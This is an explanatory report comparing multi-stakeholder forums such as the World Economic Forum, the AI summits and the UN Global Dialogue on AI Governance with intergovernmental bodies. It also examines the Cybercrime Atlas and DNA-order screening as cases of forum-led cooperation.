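# Multi-stakeholder forums such as the World Economic Forum as meeting places for technology developers and policymakers

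## What multi-stakeholder forums are and how they differ from intergovernmental bodies

A multi-stakeholder forum is a meeting or standing body in which governments, companies, civil society and experts all take part, and it usually cannot make binding rules. Civil society here means non-governmental groups that are not businesses, such as rights organisations, charities and unions. The best-known forum of this kind is the World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation that holds a private annual meeting in Davos and now gives much of its attention to technology. Other forums where technology developers meet policymakers include the Internet Governance Forum, which the UN has convened since 2006, the AI summits that governments have hosted since 2023, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

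An intergovernmental body is an organisation or negotiation whose members are states and in which only states make decisions. Examples include the UN General Assembly and conferences that draft treaties. Companies and campaigners often attend these bodies too, so attendance alone does not distinguish them from multi-stakeholder forums.

### Who attends, who decides, and what force the result has

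It takes three questions to tell the two kinds apart: who may attend, who decides, and what force the result has.

The World Economic Forum decides who attends its meetings at Davos. In 1972, according to its official chronicle, *A Partner in Shaping History*, the organisers invited only the chief executives of major companies, who could not pass their invitations on. The guest list has since grown far beyond chief executives, but the Forum still counts exclusivity as a hallmark of its meetings. Ministers have no more right to attend than campaigners do. The meeting makes no collective decisions, because the Forum's principle is not to campaign or express opinions on its participants' behalf. A rare exception came in 1973, when participants drafted and unanimously approved a code of ethics for managers. A minister and a chief executive may still reach an understanding between themselves,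 but its force depends on what each can deliver at home.

A government hosts each AI summit, and its officials decide whom to invite. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government brought together 28 countries (including Britain), the European Union, AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Only the governments signed the summit's declaration. At the next summit, in Seoul, companies signed their own document. Both texts were voluntary commitments, meaning public pledges that no law enforces.

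The Global Dialogue is a more unusual case. The UN General Assembly set its rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote that August. Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. They hold a plenary open to every group, with a high-level segment for governments, and hear the annual report of a 40-member scientific panel whose members serve in a personal capacity. Two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Such summaries appeal to diplomats largely because no one has to agree to them. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society, therefore classes the Dialogue as a discussion forum, whose outputs are these summaries and contributions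 to other UN processes.

For the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, the Assembly added intergovernmental consultations, led by the co-chairs, in which states will try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The Dialogue's discussions are open to other participants, and the co-chairs are to take their contributions into account, but only states will decide on the agreed text. That text will serve only as an input to further discussion, including a UN review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital policy that led to the Dialogue.

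A UN treaty negotiation is intergovernmental in every respect. All states may attend by right. Non-state organisations need formal permission, called accreditation, and some negotiations apply a non-objection rule, which lets a single state block an organisation's accreditation. States used a rule of this type when negotiating the UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Accredited organisations could attend, submit papers and speak when the chair gave them time, but they could not vote. The convention binds the states that ratify it, and companies cannot join it.

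| | Who may attend | Who decides | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos | Anyone the World Economic Forum invites | No one, for the meeting as a whole | None; participants may act on their own afterwards |
| AI summit | Governments, companies and others on the host's list | Governments agree a declaration; companies sign their own pledges | Political and voluntary |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, plus companies, civil society and experts | Co-chairs write a summary; in 2027 states will also seek common understandings | Input to later UN talks |
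| UN treaty negotiation | All states; others with accreditation | States | Binding law for states that ratify |

Attendance is the easiest of the three tests to observe but the least informative. Companies and campaigners attend the meetings in all four rows of the table, but what they can do there differs greatly from row to row.

### Raymond and DeNardis's classification

Scholars of internet governance faced this problem before it arose in AI policy. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, objected that a yes-or-no label of "multi-stakeholder" is too crude, and that all sorts of processes had adopted it, including some that were not very open. That year, the political scientist Mark Raymond and the internet governance scholar Laura DeNardis offered a finer scheme, which sorts arrangements by the types of actor involved and the relations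 of authority between them.

They count four types of actor: states, formal intergovernmental organisations, firms, and civil society. An arrangement must include at least two types to qualify, so there are 11 possible combinations.

Raymond and DeNardis describe four ideal types of authority. In a hierarchy, one party commands and the others have a duty to obey. In an anarchy, no party has authority over another. The other two types fall between these and are kinds of polyarchy, in which several parties share authority. The parties' formal powers are similar in a homogeneous polyarchy, like those of voters in an election, and different in a heterogeneous one, like those of a parliament and a court. Raymond and DeNardis count only the two polyarchies as multi-stakeholder. They exclude hierarchy because a party that can only obey takes no real part in governing. They exclude anarchy because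 any common enterprise needs some rules that everybody accepts, if only about who takes part and how to handle disputes. Eleven combinations of actors and two kinds of authority give 22 possible multi-stakeholder forms.

Three organisations that help to run the internet or telecommunications illustrate the scheme. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit corporation, administers domain names such as those ending in .com. It is a heterogeneous polyarchy because its committees have different formal powers. Its committee of governments can give the board formal advice, which the board must adopt or reject with written reasons. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is a homogeneous polyarchy because anyone may take part, nobody votes, and proposals advance by "rough consensus". Raymond and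 DeNardis add that participants still need technical knowledge, English and money for travel. They classify the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, as mainly a hierarchy and therefore not multi-stakeholder. Companies can pay to join its study groups, but only its 193 member states can change its constitution or the treaties it oversees.

Some multi-stakeholder bodies, including ICANN, make decisions that others have to live with, which is why the definition at the start includes "usually". Davos does not, so it fits awkwardly into Raymond and DeNardis's scheme. They define their subject as *governance*, in which the parties manage some public matter together toward an outcome, and separate it from meetings where people only discuss policy. They put the Internet Governance Forum in the second group. They thought such "talk shops" could set agendas and frame problems but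 had so far had limited influence over policymaking in practice.

On that reading, Davos has multi-stakeholder attendance but is not multi-stakeholder governance. An AI summit comes somewhat closer, as a heterogeneous arrangement in which states and companies make commitments in separate texts. A treaty negotiation does not qualify, however many organisations are accredited, because only one class of actor makes the rules. The Global Dialogue seems to combine features of a multi-stakeholder forum and an intergovernmental body, since its plenary resembles a talk shop and its 2027 consultations look like ordinary diplomacy.

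Raymond and DeNardis's test of actors requires only two of four classes, so it admits bodies that many people would hesitate to call multi-stakeholder. One example is the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the commission's members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but no one from civil society or academia. The commission passes the test because it brings together states, intergovernmental organisations and firms, but it would not meet the everyday definition, which includes civil society.

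### How access widened

The oldest of these meetings began without governments. Klaus Schwab, a German engineer and economist who taught management in Geneva, held the first European Management Symposium in Davos in January 1971, at his own financial risk. According to the World Economic Forum, about 450 participants from 31 countries spent two weeks hearing professors from American business schools and other speakers discuss corporate strategy. Schwab used the surplus to set up a foundation, the European Management Forum.

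The word "stakeholder" was there from the beginning. In a book on managing engineering firms, published that same year, Schwab argued that managers must serve everyone with an interest in the company: owners, creditors, customers, suppliers, employees, and government and society. His diagram shows the company in the middle and the stakeholders in a ring around it. When UN diplomats speak of stakeholders, they usually picture a public problem at the centre, with companies among the parties around it. The two usages have since become mixed, so it often helps to ask which one a speaker means.

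Politicians began attending Davos gradually. In 1972 Pierre Werner of Luxembourg became the first head of government to speak there, presenting a plan for European monetary union. The collapse of fixed exchange rates and the Yom Kippur War in 1973 pushed the programme from management toward economics and politics, and in January 1974 the organisers began to invite political leaders more generally. Mexico sent the first official delegation from outside Europe in 1975. A year later 26 developing countries, most with delegations led by a minister, took part in an exchange programme with a UN agency, where they could present investment projects to the executives. By 1987, when the foundation took the name World Economic Forum, governments were a normal part of the meeting. But they had joined a business gathering, and many had come to find investors.

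At the UN, by contrast, companies and civil society sought a place in a process that belonged to states, the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Governments there argued over the internet's naming system, which ICANN ran under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Many wanted American control to end, and some wanted the ITU to take over. They could not agree in Geneva, so they left the matter to a working group of 40 people from governments, business and civil society. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, asked the group to define internet governance. Most of its members were government officials, and the United States stayed out.

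States adopted the group's definition at the World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis, in the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). It defines internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", in developing and applying the shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape the internet. The next paragraph of the agenda sets out those roles. Authority over public policy is "the sovereign right of States", business has an important role in technical and economic matters, and civil society has one "especially at community level". People who want companies and campaigners to take part can therefore cite the definition's list of participants, even though the phrase "in their respective roles" also supports leaving decisions to states. The states probably could not have agreed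 without wording that both sides could use.

The same document created the Internet Governance Forum, as a compromise between governments that wanted to reduce the American role and the United States, which refused to give it up. The Forum first met in Athens in 2006. The states gave it a broad mandate to discuss public policy, share good practice, identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate", make recommendations. But it would have no oversight function, replace no existing body, stay out of the internet's day-to-day operation, and work as a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". Accepting these limits allowed the Forum to be open, so companies and campaigners could attend a UN meeting about the internet without needing approval by vote or risking exclusion because a state objected.

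Contact between technology companies and officials became more continuous in 2016. That October, the World Economic Forum announced a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco, close to the companies whose products it would discuss ("fourth industrial revolution" is Schwab's name for the present wave of digital and biological technologies). The centre had staff who could work on policy between the annual January meetings. Similar centres followed in other countries, and the World Economic Forum announced five more in January 2026. In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that later admitted universities and civil society groups. The companies issued the first invitations, and no governments were among the founders.

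The AI summit series brought heads of government into direct contact with the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. India's AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in June 2027. As the hosts widened the agenda, the titles changed from safety to action to impact, and the guest lists grew. The series has no permanent organisation, so each host decides whom to invite and what to ask of them.

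The Global Dialogue also widened access to states that the earlier meetings had left out. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports the UN's argument that countries with advanced AI industries have done most to shape the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Every government has an equal seat in the Dialogue. Representatives of 170 countries attended its first session, compared with 28 at Bletchley.

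"Access" has meant different things over these fifty years. Executives got to meet ministers at Davos, campaigners got to take part in a UN process at the Internet Governance Forum, and poorer states got to join a conversation about AI in Geneva. A forum can provide one kind of access but not another. Davos gives a large company excellent access to ministers while keeping most of the public out. A union official may get into the Internet Governance Forum easily but struggle to influence policy there, because the decisions are made elsewhere.

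### The World Economic Forum today

The World Economic Forum is legally a private foundation. No treaty created it, and it has no member states. People sometimes mistake it for an international organisation like the World Bank because of the people and organisations it associates with.

The Forum still has a slightly unusual standing in Switzerland. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement signed with the WEF* (2015) records that the Swiss government recognised the Forum as an "other international body" in December 2014 and signed an agreement with it at Davos the following month. Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007) allows such a body to receive privileges, immunities and facilities exceptionally if, among other conditions, it works closely with states or intergovernmental organisations on tasks that are normally theirs and plays a key role in an important area of international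 relations. The government said the agreement's purpose was to confirm the Forum's status as a foundation, and gave help with recruiting staff as an example of what it provides. The World Economic Forum (2015) announced the agreement as confirming its role as "an International Institution for Public-Private Cooperation", but this description does not make the Forum a body in which states make decisions.

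The World Economic Forum gets most of its money from about 1,000 member companies, mostly large multinationals, which pay annual fees that rise with their level of involvement. In the accounts accompanying its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), the income it has received in advance consists of membership, partnership and registration fees.

A board of trustees oversees the foundation and a managing board runs it. The World Economic Forum's *Our leadership and governance* lists the trustees' co-chairs as Larry Fink, who heads the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche. Both took over in 2025, after Schwab's departure. Alois Zwinggi is president and chief executive. The other trustees include the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization and the European Central Bank, the president of Singapore, Rwanda's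 technology minister, and the chief executives of Salesforce and Accenture. According to the Forum, trustees do not represent any personal or professional interests. Under this rule, a serving minister does not represent her government on the board, whereas she would in an intergovernmental body.

The Forum works on AI mainly through a membership network that it launched in June 2023 as the AI Governance Alliance and now calls the AI Global Alliance. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* lists 603 members from more than 500 organisations, while its *AI Global Alliance* lists more than 1,200 individual members and 600 organisations. Neither page is dated, so the difference may reflect growth or a different way of counting. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum*, which still uses the older name, lists about 600 members from 460 organisations.

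The members work in seven tracks. One brings policymakers and regulators together on AI governance, and another gathers chief science officers and AI producers to develop technical guardrails for advanced systems. The other five cover AI in industry, companies organised around AI, regional competitiveness, energy, and an awards programme for successful business applications.

The tracks mostly produce reports. The Alliance's timeline lists 14 reports or report series between October 2024 and June 2026, on subjects including AI agents, energy use, national AI infrastructure and the reorganisation of companies. Only two of the 14 titles mention governance or regulation. Titles are a rough guide to contents, but they suggest that the Alliance now puts more effort into helping organisations adopt AI than its original name implies.

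### From a conversation to a law

The steps below follow one question along the whole route. The question is how much an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, may do without a person's approval. Some of the steps have happened and others are imaginary.

Suppose a bank's chief executive tells a finance minister at Davos that customers have begun to let agents make payments for them, and that nobody knows who is liable when an agent pays the wrong person. The minister may ask an official to look into the issue, and the executive may ask the Forum to add it to a working group's agenda.

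The Alliance published an introduction to AI agents in December 2024, a report on how to evaluate and govern them in November 2025, and a playbook on how to adopt and authorise them in May 2026. The Forum controls this working group stage, because its staff decide whom to invite, what to ask and what to publish. A good report can give officials a vocabulary, and a ministry with no AI specialists may well adopt all of its categories.

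The World Economic Forum can promote a pledge, but only a company can commit itself to one. For example, if the host of a summit asks developers to promise that their agents will not make payments above a certain sum unless a person approves, the Forum can suggest the wording and help gather signatures. A company that later drops the promise will face bad publicity and perhaps some awkward meetings. Withholding an invitation is about the strongest sanction the Forum has.

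To turn the pledge into law, the ministry has to draft a bill and a legislature has to debate, amend and pass it. A regulator then enforces the law, and courts interpret it. Each of these institutions can ignore the working group. For a rule that binds several countries, governments would have to negotiate a treaty or each pass matching laws.

A forum's power to decide anything therefore ends with its published report. Its influence may last much longer, because others adopt its definitions or an official remembers a conversation. That influence is real but hard to trace, and most disagreement about these forums is about how large it is and who has it.

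### Security-relevant governance

Everything on that route could happen more or less in public, but security-relevant governance could not, because key facts are often secret. Such governance covers rules and decisions on military use, cyber operations, theft of models, chip exports and dangerous capabilities.

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign government is trying to steal a developer's weights, the developer needs to know at once. But the agency cannot describe the threat in an open meeting without revealing how it found out, and the developer will not want to describe its defences there either.

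To test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, testers must ask it for that help and judge its answers. Regulators need to know the results, but a full account of the answers that worked would be a partial set of instructions. Those who hold the results therefore have reason to share them with only a few people.

The UN General Assembly dealt with part of this by limiting the Global Dialogue and its scientific panel to the non-military domain. Theft of models and dangerous capabilities in civilian systems remain within the Dialogue's scope, even though they also involve secret facts. The line between civilian and military AI is also blurred. At the opening session in Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but that "AI does not respect that line", since the same models and chips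 were already in use on the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

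## Why supporters say governments need these forums

Supporters argue for multi-stakeholder forums because officials may not know what technology developers know. Secrecy is one reason for this gap. Another is that companies build most advanced AI, and governments never had much of the relevant knowledge.

Supporters argue that companies hold knowledge governments need, that informal talks move faster than treaties, that rivals who refuse to negotiate may still attend a meeting, and that those who help write a rule are more likely to follow it. Among these supporters, World Economic Forum staff defend meetings like their own, while researchers at New York University's non-profit Center on International Cooperation want companies to take part in a UN-led process.

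### Companies hold the knowledge

*Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief that the NYU Center on International Cooperation offered as a contribution to the UN's Global Dialogue, concludes that "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes." It reports that industry produced nearly 90 percent of the world's most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. *Artificial intelligence and the governance vacuum*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, traces the figure to Stanford University's AI Index.

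If a ministry wants developers to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack before they release it, the officials drafting the rule need to know which tests exist, how long they take, and how much a model changes after release. Most of the people who know this work for the developers. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), another paper from the Center, therefore calls for companies to take part as "active stakeholders, not bystanders offering voluntary disclosure". In remarks on the Dialogue, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, also asked for an open, multi-stakeholder format, and for discussions "grounded in real-world implementation experience", which its members have.

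The argument is probably strongest for countries with no AI industry. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to ITU figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij, and more than 150 countries have no such centres. Unlike officials in Washington, a minister from a small state cannot summon a developer's executives, and a forum may be the only place where she can question them.

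The 90 percent figure shows who builds the models, but not whether companies will share what they know or whether a forum is the best way to learn it. A government can also require disclosure by law, or hire engineers and test models itself. Developers do not know everything that matters, either. A teachers' union, for example, may know more than they do about how pupils use a chatbot. That is a reason to prefer a forum that includes civil society to a private meeting between ministers and executives, or to closed diplomacy such as the UN cyber talks from which states have shut out experts.

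Camelli and de Mooij would not accept the knowledge argument as a defence of every forum. They warn that "club arrangements" would produce rules that reflect the power of a few AI actors, and they think only the UN can bring together AI regulators, developers and representatives of the public. A private, invitation-only meeting is the kind of club they have in mind, or close to it.

### Informal talks move faster than treaties

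Cathy Li, who heads the World Economic Forum's Centre for AI Excellence, argued for faster action soon after the Bletchley summit. In *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration*, she wrote that regulators were struggling to keep up with AI and that declarations were not enough without action. Her proposed solution was the Forum's AI Governance Alliance, which then had just over 200 members. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They argue against consolidating cooperation and think that only a "networked and distributed" form of it can respond to the pace of AI.

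Timetables partly support the claim that forums can work faster than treaty negotiations. The UN adopted its cybercrime convention five years after deciding to negotiate it. The World Economic Forum announced its Cybercrime Atlas, a joint research project on criminal groups, in January 2023, and the participants finished two research packages that year.

But a research package is not binding, whereas a convention can oblige a state to change its criminal law and help foreign investigators. Forums are quick partly because they leave others to negotiate binding rules. At most, an early start in a forum may shorten a later negotiation.

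### Rivals may attend even when they will not negotiate

Attending a meeting commits a government to very little, so a government that would refuse formal talks may still send a minister to a forum, where the minister can speak to a rival in private. Børge Brende, then the World Economic Forum's president, told the Davos meeting of January 2026 that dialogue was "not a luxury, but a necessity". *4 takeaways from Davos 2026*, the Forum's own account of the week, reports that close to 3,000 leaders came from more than 130 countries (Markovitz, Hall and Whiting, 2026). The speakers included US President Donald Trump, Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng.

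Their most striking example is the dispute over Greenland, which Trump wanted the United States to acquire, though that dispute had nothing to do with technology. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary-general, said on the Wednesday that he was working on it behind the scenes and could not do so in public. Trump ruled out force a few hours later, and by Thursday morning the two men had announced a "framework deal". Davos was evidently a convenient place to calm the quarrel, but it might not have lasted any longer without the forum, because NATO's members have plenty of other places to meet.

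On AI, the Bletchley summit is better evidence, since the United States and China both signed its declaration. The first session of the UN's Global Dialogue was open to more countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) calls it the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN member states together with companies, civil society and academics, although only 170 countries sent representatives. The widening divide in the article's title suggests that a forum can keep rivals in contact, which may matter a great deal in a crisis, without bringing their policies any closer.

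### Those who help write a rule are likelier to follow it

A company that helps draft a rule will understand it, will have had the chance to point out anything unworkable, and would look bad if it then ignored the rule. Supporters infer that participation leads to compliance, but direct evidence for this is scarce. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) comes fairly close, summarising discussions in which participants warned that people may reject rules as illegitimate if only a few had a part in making them. However, a company can accept that a rule is legitimate and still break it.

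Even good compliance would be ambiguous evidence, because a company that helps draft a rule may steer it toward what the company already does and then comply without changing anything. A useful test needs promises that are hard to keep, such as some of the safety commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024.

### The Cybercrime Atlas

The World Economic Forum has also hosted or helped lead projects with more concrete products. Two of them concern security, where an open forum would be expected to have the most trouble.

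A fraud gang may work from one country, rent servers in another and move its money through a third. Each bank or security company sees only part of the network, and police have legal powers only within their own borders. The Cybercrime Atlas, hosted by the World Economic Forum, is meant to combine what each of them knows. In the Forum's *Forum-hosted Cybercrime Initiative to Boost Coordination between Private Sector and Law Enforcement* (2023), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that sharing information across sectors was crucial to disrupting cybercrime "quickly, and at scale".

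Microsoft, the security company Fortinet, PayPal and Banco Santander funded the launch, and the Forum houses the project's secretariat. According to the World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025), a report on the project's second year, the number of participating organisations rose from 22 to more than 30. They include security companies, banks, cryptocurrency firms and a Dutch research institute. The Forum does not name the researchers, for operational security. No single company dominates the work. Among the ten that contributed most in April and May 2025, the largest share was 21 percent.

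The researchers begin with open-source intelligence, which is information they can gather without special legal powers, such as domain names and social media accounts. They trace links between these and try to work out who is behind them. They also look for "choke points" that many criminals depend on, such as a hosting company that tolerates crime or a service that recruits people to move stolen money. Findings that the participants judge usable go into an intelligence package for participants and their law enforcement partners.

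The World Economic Forum's first-year report, *Cybercrime Atlas* (2024), lists seven packages and more than 10,000 data points. By October 2025 the Forum counted 13 packages and more than 17,000 data points, and said the research had supported four cross-border operations in 2024–2025. These are the Forum's own figures, and most of the research remains confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge its quality.

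INTERPOL, the organisation through which national police forces cooperate, provides some independent confirmation. Its *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) lists the Atlas as one of seven partners in Operation Serengeti, which police in 19 African countries carried out that autumn. The Atlas was also one of nine partners in Serengeti 2.0 the following summer. Before that operation, investigators received details of suspicious internet addresses, domains and the servers that criminals use to control infected machines, according to INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025). INTERPOL credits the partners collectively, so the Atlas's share is unknown. INTERPOL's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026) lists the Atlas as one of five partners in Operation Red Card 2.0.

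Security companies were helping INTERPOL well before the Atlas existed. INTERPOL's *Operation across Africa identifies cyber-criminals and at-risk online infrastructure* (2022) names Fortinet, Group-IB, Kaspersky and Trend Micro among eight suppliers of intelligence for the first Africa Cyber Surge operation. A year later, analysts used data from Group-IB, Trend Micro, Kaspersky and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to write reports that listed 3,786 control servers and 1,415 phishing links and domains, according to INTERPOL's *Cybercrime* (2023). Companies continued to help directly once the Atlas was running. INTERPOL's *574 arrests and USD 3 million recovered in coordinated cybercrime operation*, on Operation Sentinel, thanks five private partners but not the Atlas.

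| Operation | When | Arrests | Did INTERPOL name the Atlas as a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa Cyber Surge | July–November 2022 | 11 | No; the Atlas did not yet exist |
| Africa Cyber Surge II | Four months from April 2023 | 14 | No; the Atlas was just starting |
| Serengeti | September–October 2024 | 1,006 | Yes, with six others |
| Serengeti 2.0 | June–August 2025 | 1,209 | Yes, with eight others |
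| Sentinel | Late 2025 | 574 | No |
| Red Card 2.0 | December 2025–January 2026 | 651 | Yes, with four others |

The number of arrests rose sharply just as the Atlas began work, but the Atlas may not be the cause, because the operations had also changed. The first Cyber Surge concentrated on removing the infrastructure that criminals used, while Serengeti targeted the criminals themselves. Sentinel led to hundreds of arrests without the Atlas listed as a partner, although police may still have used the Atlas's earlier research. The latest operation, Serengeti III, led to 1,462 arrests in the summer of 2026. Help Net Security's *Africa cybercrime crackdown nets 1,462 arrests and over $105 million* (2026) names five of the private firms that helped and does not mention the Atlas, but its list is incomplete.

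The Atlas did not add much data either. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share information about attacks, exchange more than 12 million data points a month, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). The Atlas had gathered about 17,000 in two years. The two totals measure different things, since the Alliance's members upload data in a standard format while the Atlas's researchers vet theirs together. Even so, getting more data would not be a good reason to set up the Atlas.

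The Atlas seems to have given companies that INTERPOL did not already work with a way to contribute. Nisos, an American investigations firm, is absent from INTERPOL's list of partners for Red Card 2.0. In *Turning Intelligence Into Impact* (2026), Nisos says that it contributed through the Atlas, which it describes as a bridge between what private investigators can see and what police can act on. This is marketing, but the point is plausible. Fortinet, which had supplied INTERPOL directly in 2022, also used the Atlas for Red Card 2.0, according to SecurityBrief UK's *INTERPOL cybercrime sweep in Africa recovers USD $4.3m* (2026). A smaller firm may have had no other channel to INTERPOL.

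The other addition was joint research, which an interview in Help Net Security's *WEF Cybercrime Atlas* presents as a way for organisations to learn what each can do to disrupt a criminal group. A bank can freeze an account and a domain specialist can recognise a fraudulent site, but each has to know that the other is looking at the same gang. The participants also designed training for police and prosecutors from more than 40 countries on how to use outside expertise. They probably would not have done this separately, because no company had much reason to pay for it alone.

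The World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime is borderless* (2025) calls INTERPOL the "trusted coordinator" of Serengeti 2.0 and describes the Forum's own Atlas as one of several contributors. Police in each country made the arrests.

### Screening DNA orders

Some companies make DNA to order for laboratories. A customer could order parts of a dangerous virus, so a careful supplier compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and checks who the buyer is. Several large suppliers have done this under a common protocol since 2009. But screening costs money, and a supplier that skips it can charge less.

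The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit focused on nuclear and biological risks, worked on the problem with the World Economic Forum. Their joint report, *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* (2020), proposed a common mechanism for screening DNA sequences. NTI said the mechanism would give existing suppliers a cheaper way to keep their screening up to date and let new suppliers enter the market without having to develop their own. It would also assure governments that suppliers in their countries met current security standards.

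NTI and the Forum then convened a technical consortium to work out the details. NTI (2022) reports that more than 20 people from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America attended the consortium's third annual meeting that May. They came from industry, academia, philanthropy and international organisations, and discussed a new tool for screening sequences and better ways to check customers. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a journal article that introduces the resulting Common Mechanism, lists the obstacles it was meant to overcome, including cost, differences between countries, the need to fit existing commercial practice, and benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. NTI says it also planned to have the mechanism built into benchtop machines.

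The 2020 report said that someone would have to oversee and maintain the mechanism, as NTI noted at its launch. That job went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva that grew out of NTI's work and began operating in 2024, so neither the Forum nor its consortium had to become a permanent regulator.

The Forum's contribution is harder to identify here than with the Atlas. The large suppliers would have gone on screening without it. NTI says it ran the project as part of its own biosecurity programme, and it might well have built a tool with another partner or alone. The Forum co-published the report and helped convene the consortium, which probably made it easier for an American security organisation to get a hearing from companies and officials abroad. The more distinctive result was a shared tool for suppliers that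 could not afford to develop one, and NTI deserves most of the credit for it.

The evidence of effects is also weaker. INTERPOL can count arrests, but there is no record of dangerous orders that were never placed. A good measure would be how many suppliers began screening because the tool was available, and how much of the market they cover.

### Why these projects suited a forum

In each project, the participants wanted roughly the same thing. Banks, security companies and police all lose when fraud gangs prosper, and no reputable DNA supplier wants to have sold the material for an epidemic. They could disagree about who should pay or do the work, but a convener can help with such disagreements.

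They could also share the necessary information. The Atlas's founders chose open sources partly to make this easier. Facts from these sources become sensitive only when researchers use them to build an assessment of a criminal group, so the participants avoided long arguments about whether they could lawfully exchange data. They could then protect the finished assessments with the Traffic Light Protocol, an existing set of labels for how widely a document may circulate. A DNA supplier can run a common screening tool on its own orders without showing them to competitors.

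Finally, neither project needed to impose legal obligations on a state. African police forces could already arrest fraudsters, and DNA suppliers could start screening whenever they liked. This made both projects easier to start, but it limits the DNA project in particular, because a customer whom one supplier turns away can try another that does not screen. Only governments can close that gap, by making screening compulsory.

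The Atlas's scope shows how much depended on these conditions. In its first two years, the project left out hackers who work for governments. The Forum says other researchers already covered them well. The choice also spared police and companies from several countries the much harder task of agreeing on which government was behind an attack.

### What attendance leaves hidden

Frontier AI meets these conditions less well, and some of the clearest warnings come from people who want companies included. The NYU Center on International Cooperation says in its brief that existing arrangements rest on three flawed premises, one of which is that there is a single "private sector" for governments to consult. A developer that sells access to its models, a chip maker and a start-up that builds on another company's model may want different rules. If a forum gives business one seat, whoever fills it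 will speak for some of these companies and against others.

The brief also rejects the premise that regulators can see what happens in frontier AI development, and finds that current forms of participation don't provide the transparency that effective oversight requires. An executive can describe a company's safety tests to ministers without showing them the results or saying which tests the company decided not to run. The ministers leave better informed, but only about what the company chose to tell them. This weakens the argument from knowledge at its most important point, because the facts governments most need are often the ones a developer has the most reason to withhold.

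The Center considers disengagement harmful to both states and firms, and does not conclude that companies should stay away. It wants clearer criteria for holding participants to account, and institutions that connect the power to make rules with knowledge of how the technology works. The brief deliberately leaves their design to a second paper, for which the Center plans to consult companies and other stakeholders.

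## Why others want decisions kept with states

If a company tells ministers only what it wants them to know, governments can demand more information, or they can hear the company's evidence and then decide without the company. People who prefer the second option object to giving companies and campaigners a share in decisions, but do not necessarily want to exclude them from meetings. Many also object to private organisers choosing which governments take part.

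### The case for state-led bodies

Only states can make binding international law. A government that ratifies a treaty takes on a duty to the other parties, can change its own law to meet that duty, and can fine companies that break that law. It is also accountable for the result, since voters may remove it, its courts may overrule it, and other states may demand that it comply. No one is accountable in this way when a pledge made at a forum turns out badly, because the organisers only convened the meeting and each company was one participant among many.

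Accountability to voters means little in countries without free elections, and some of the governments that argue most strongly for keeping decisions with states run such countries. But even these governments are legally responsible to other states for the treaties they ratify, while no forum has a comparable responsibility for its reports.

State-led bodies are also arguably fairer to small countries. In the UN General Assembly, Kiribati and China each have one vote, whereas the host of an invitation-only forum decides which states can attend. A government that is absent while others agree on terminology and priorities may later receive a finished text that it can only accept or refuse.

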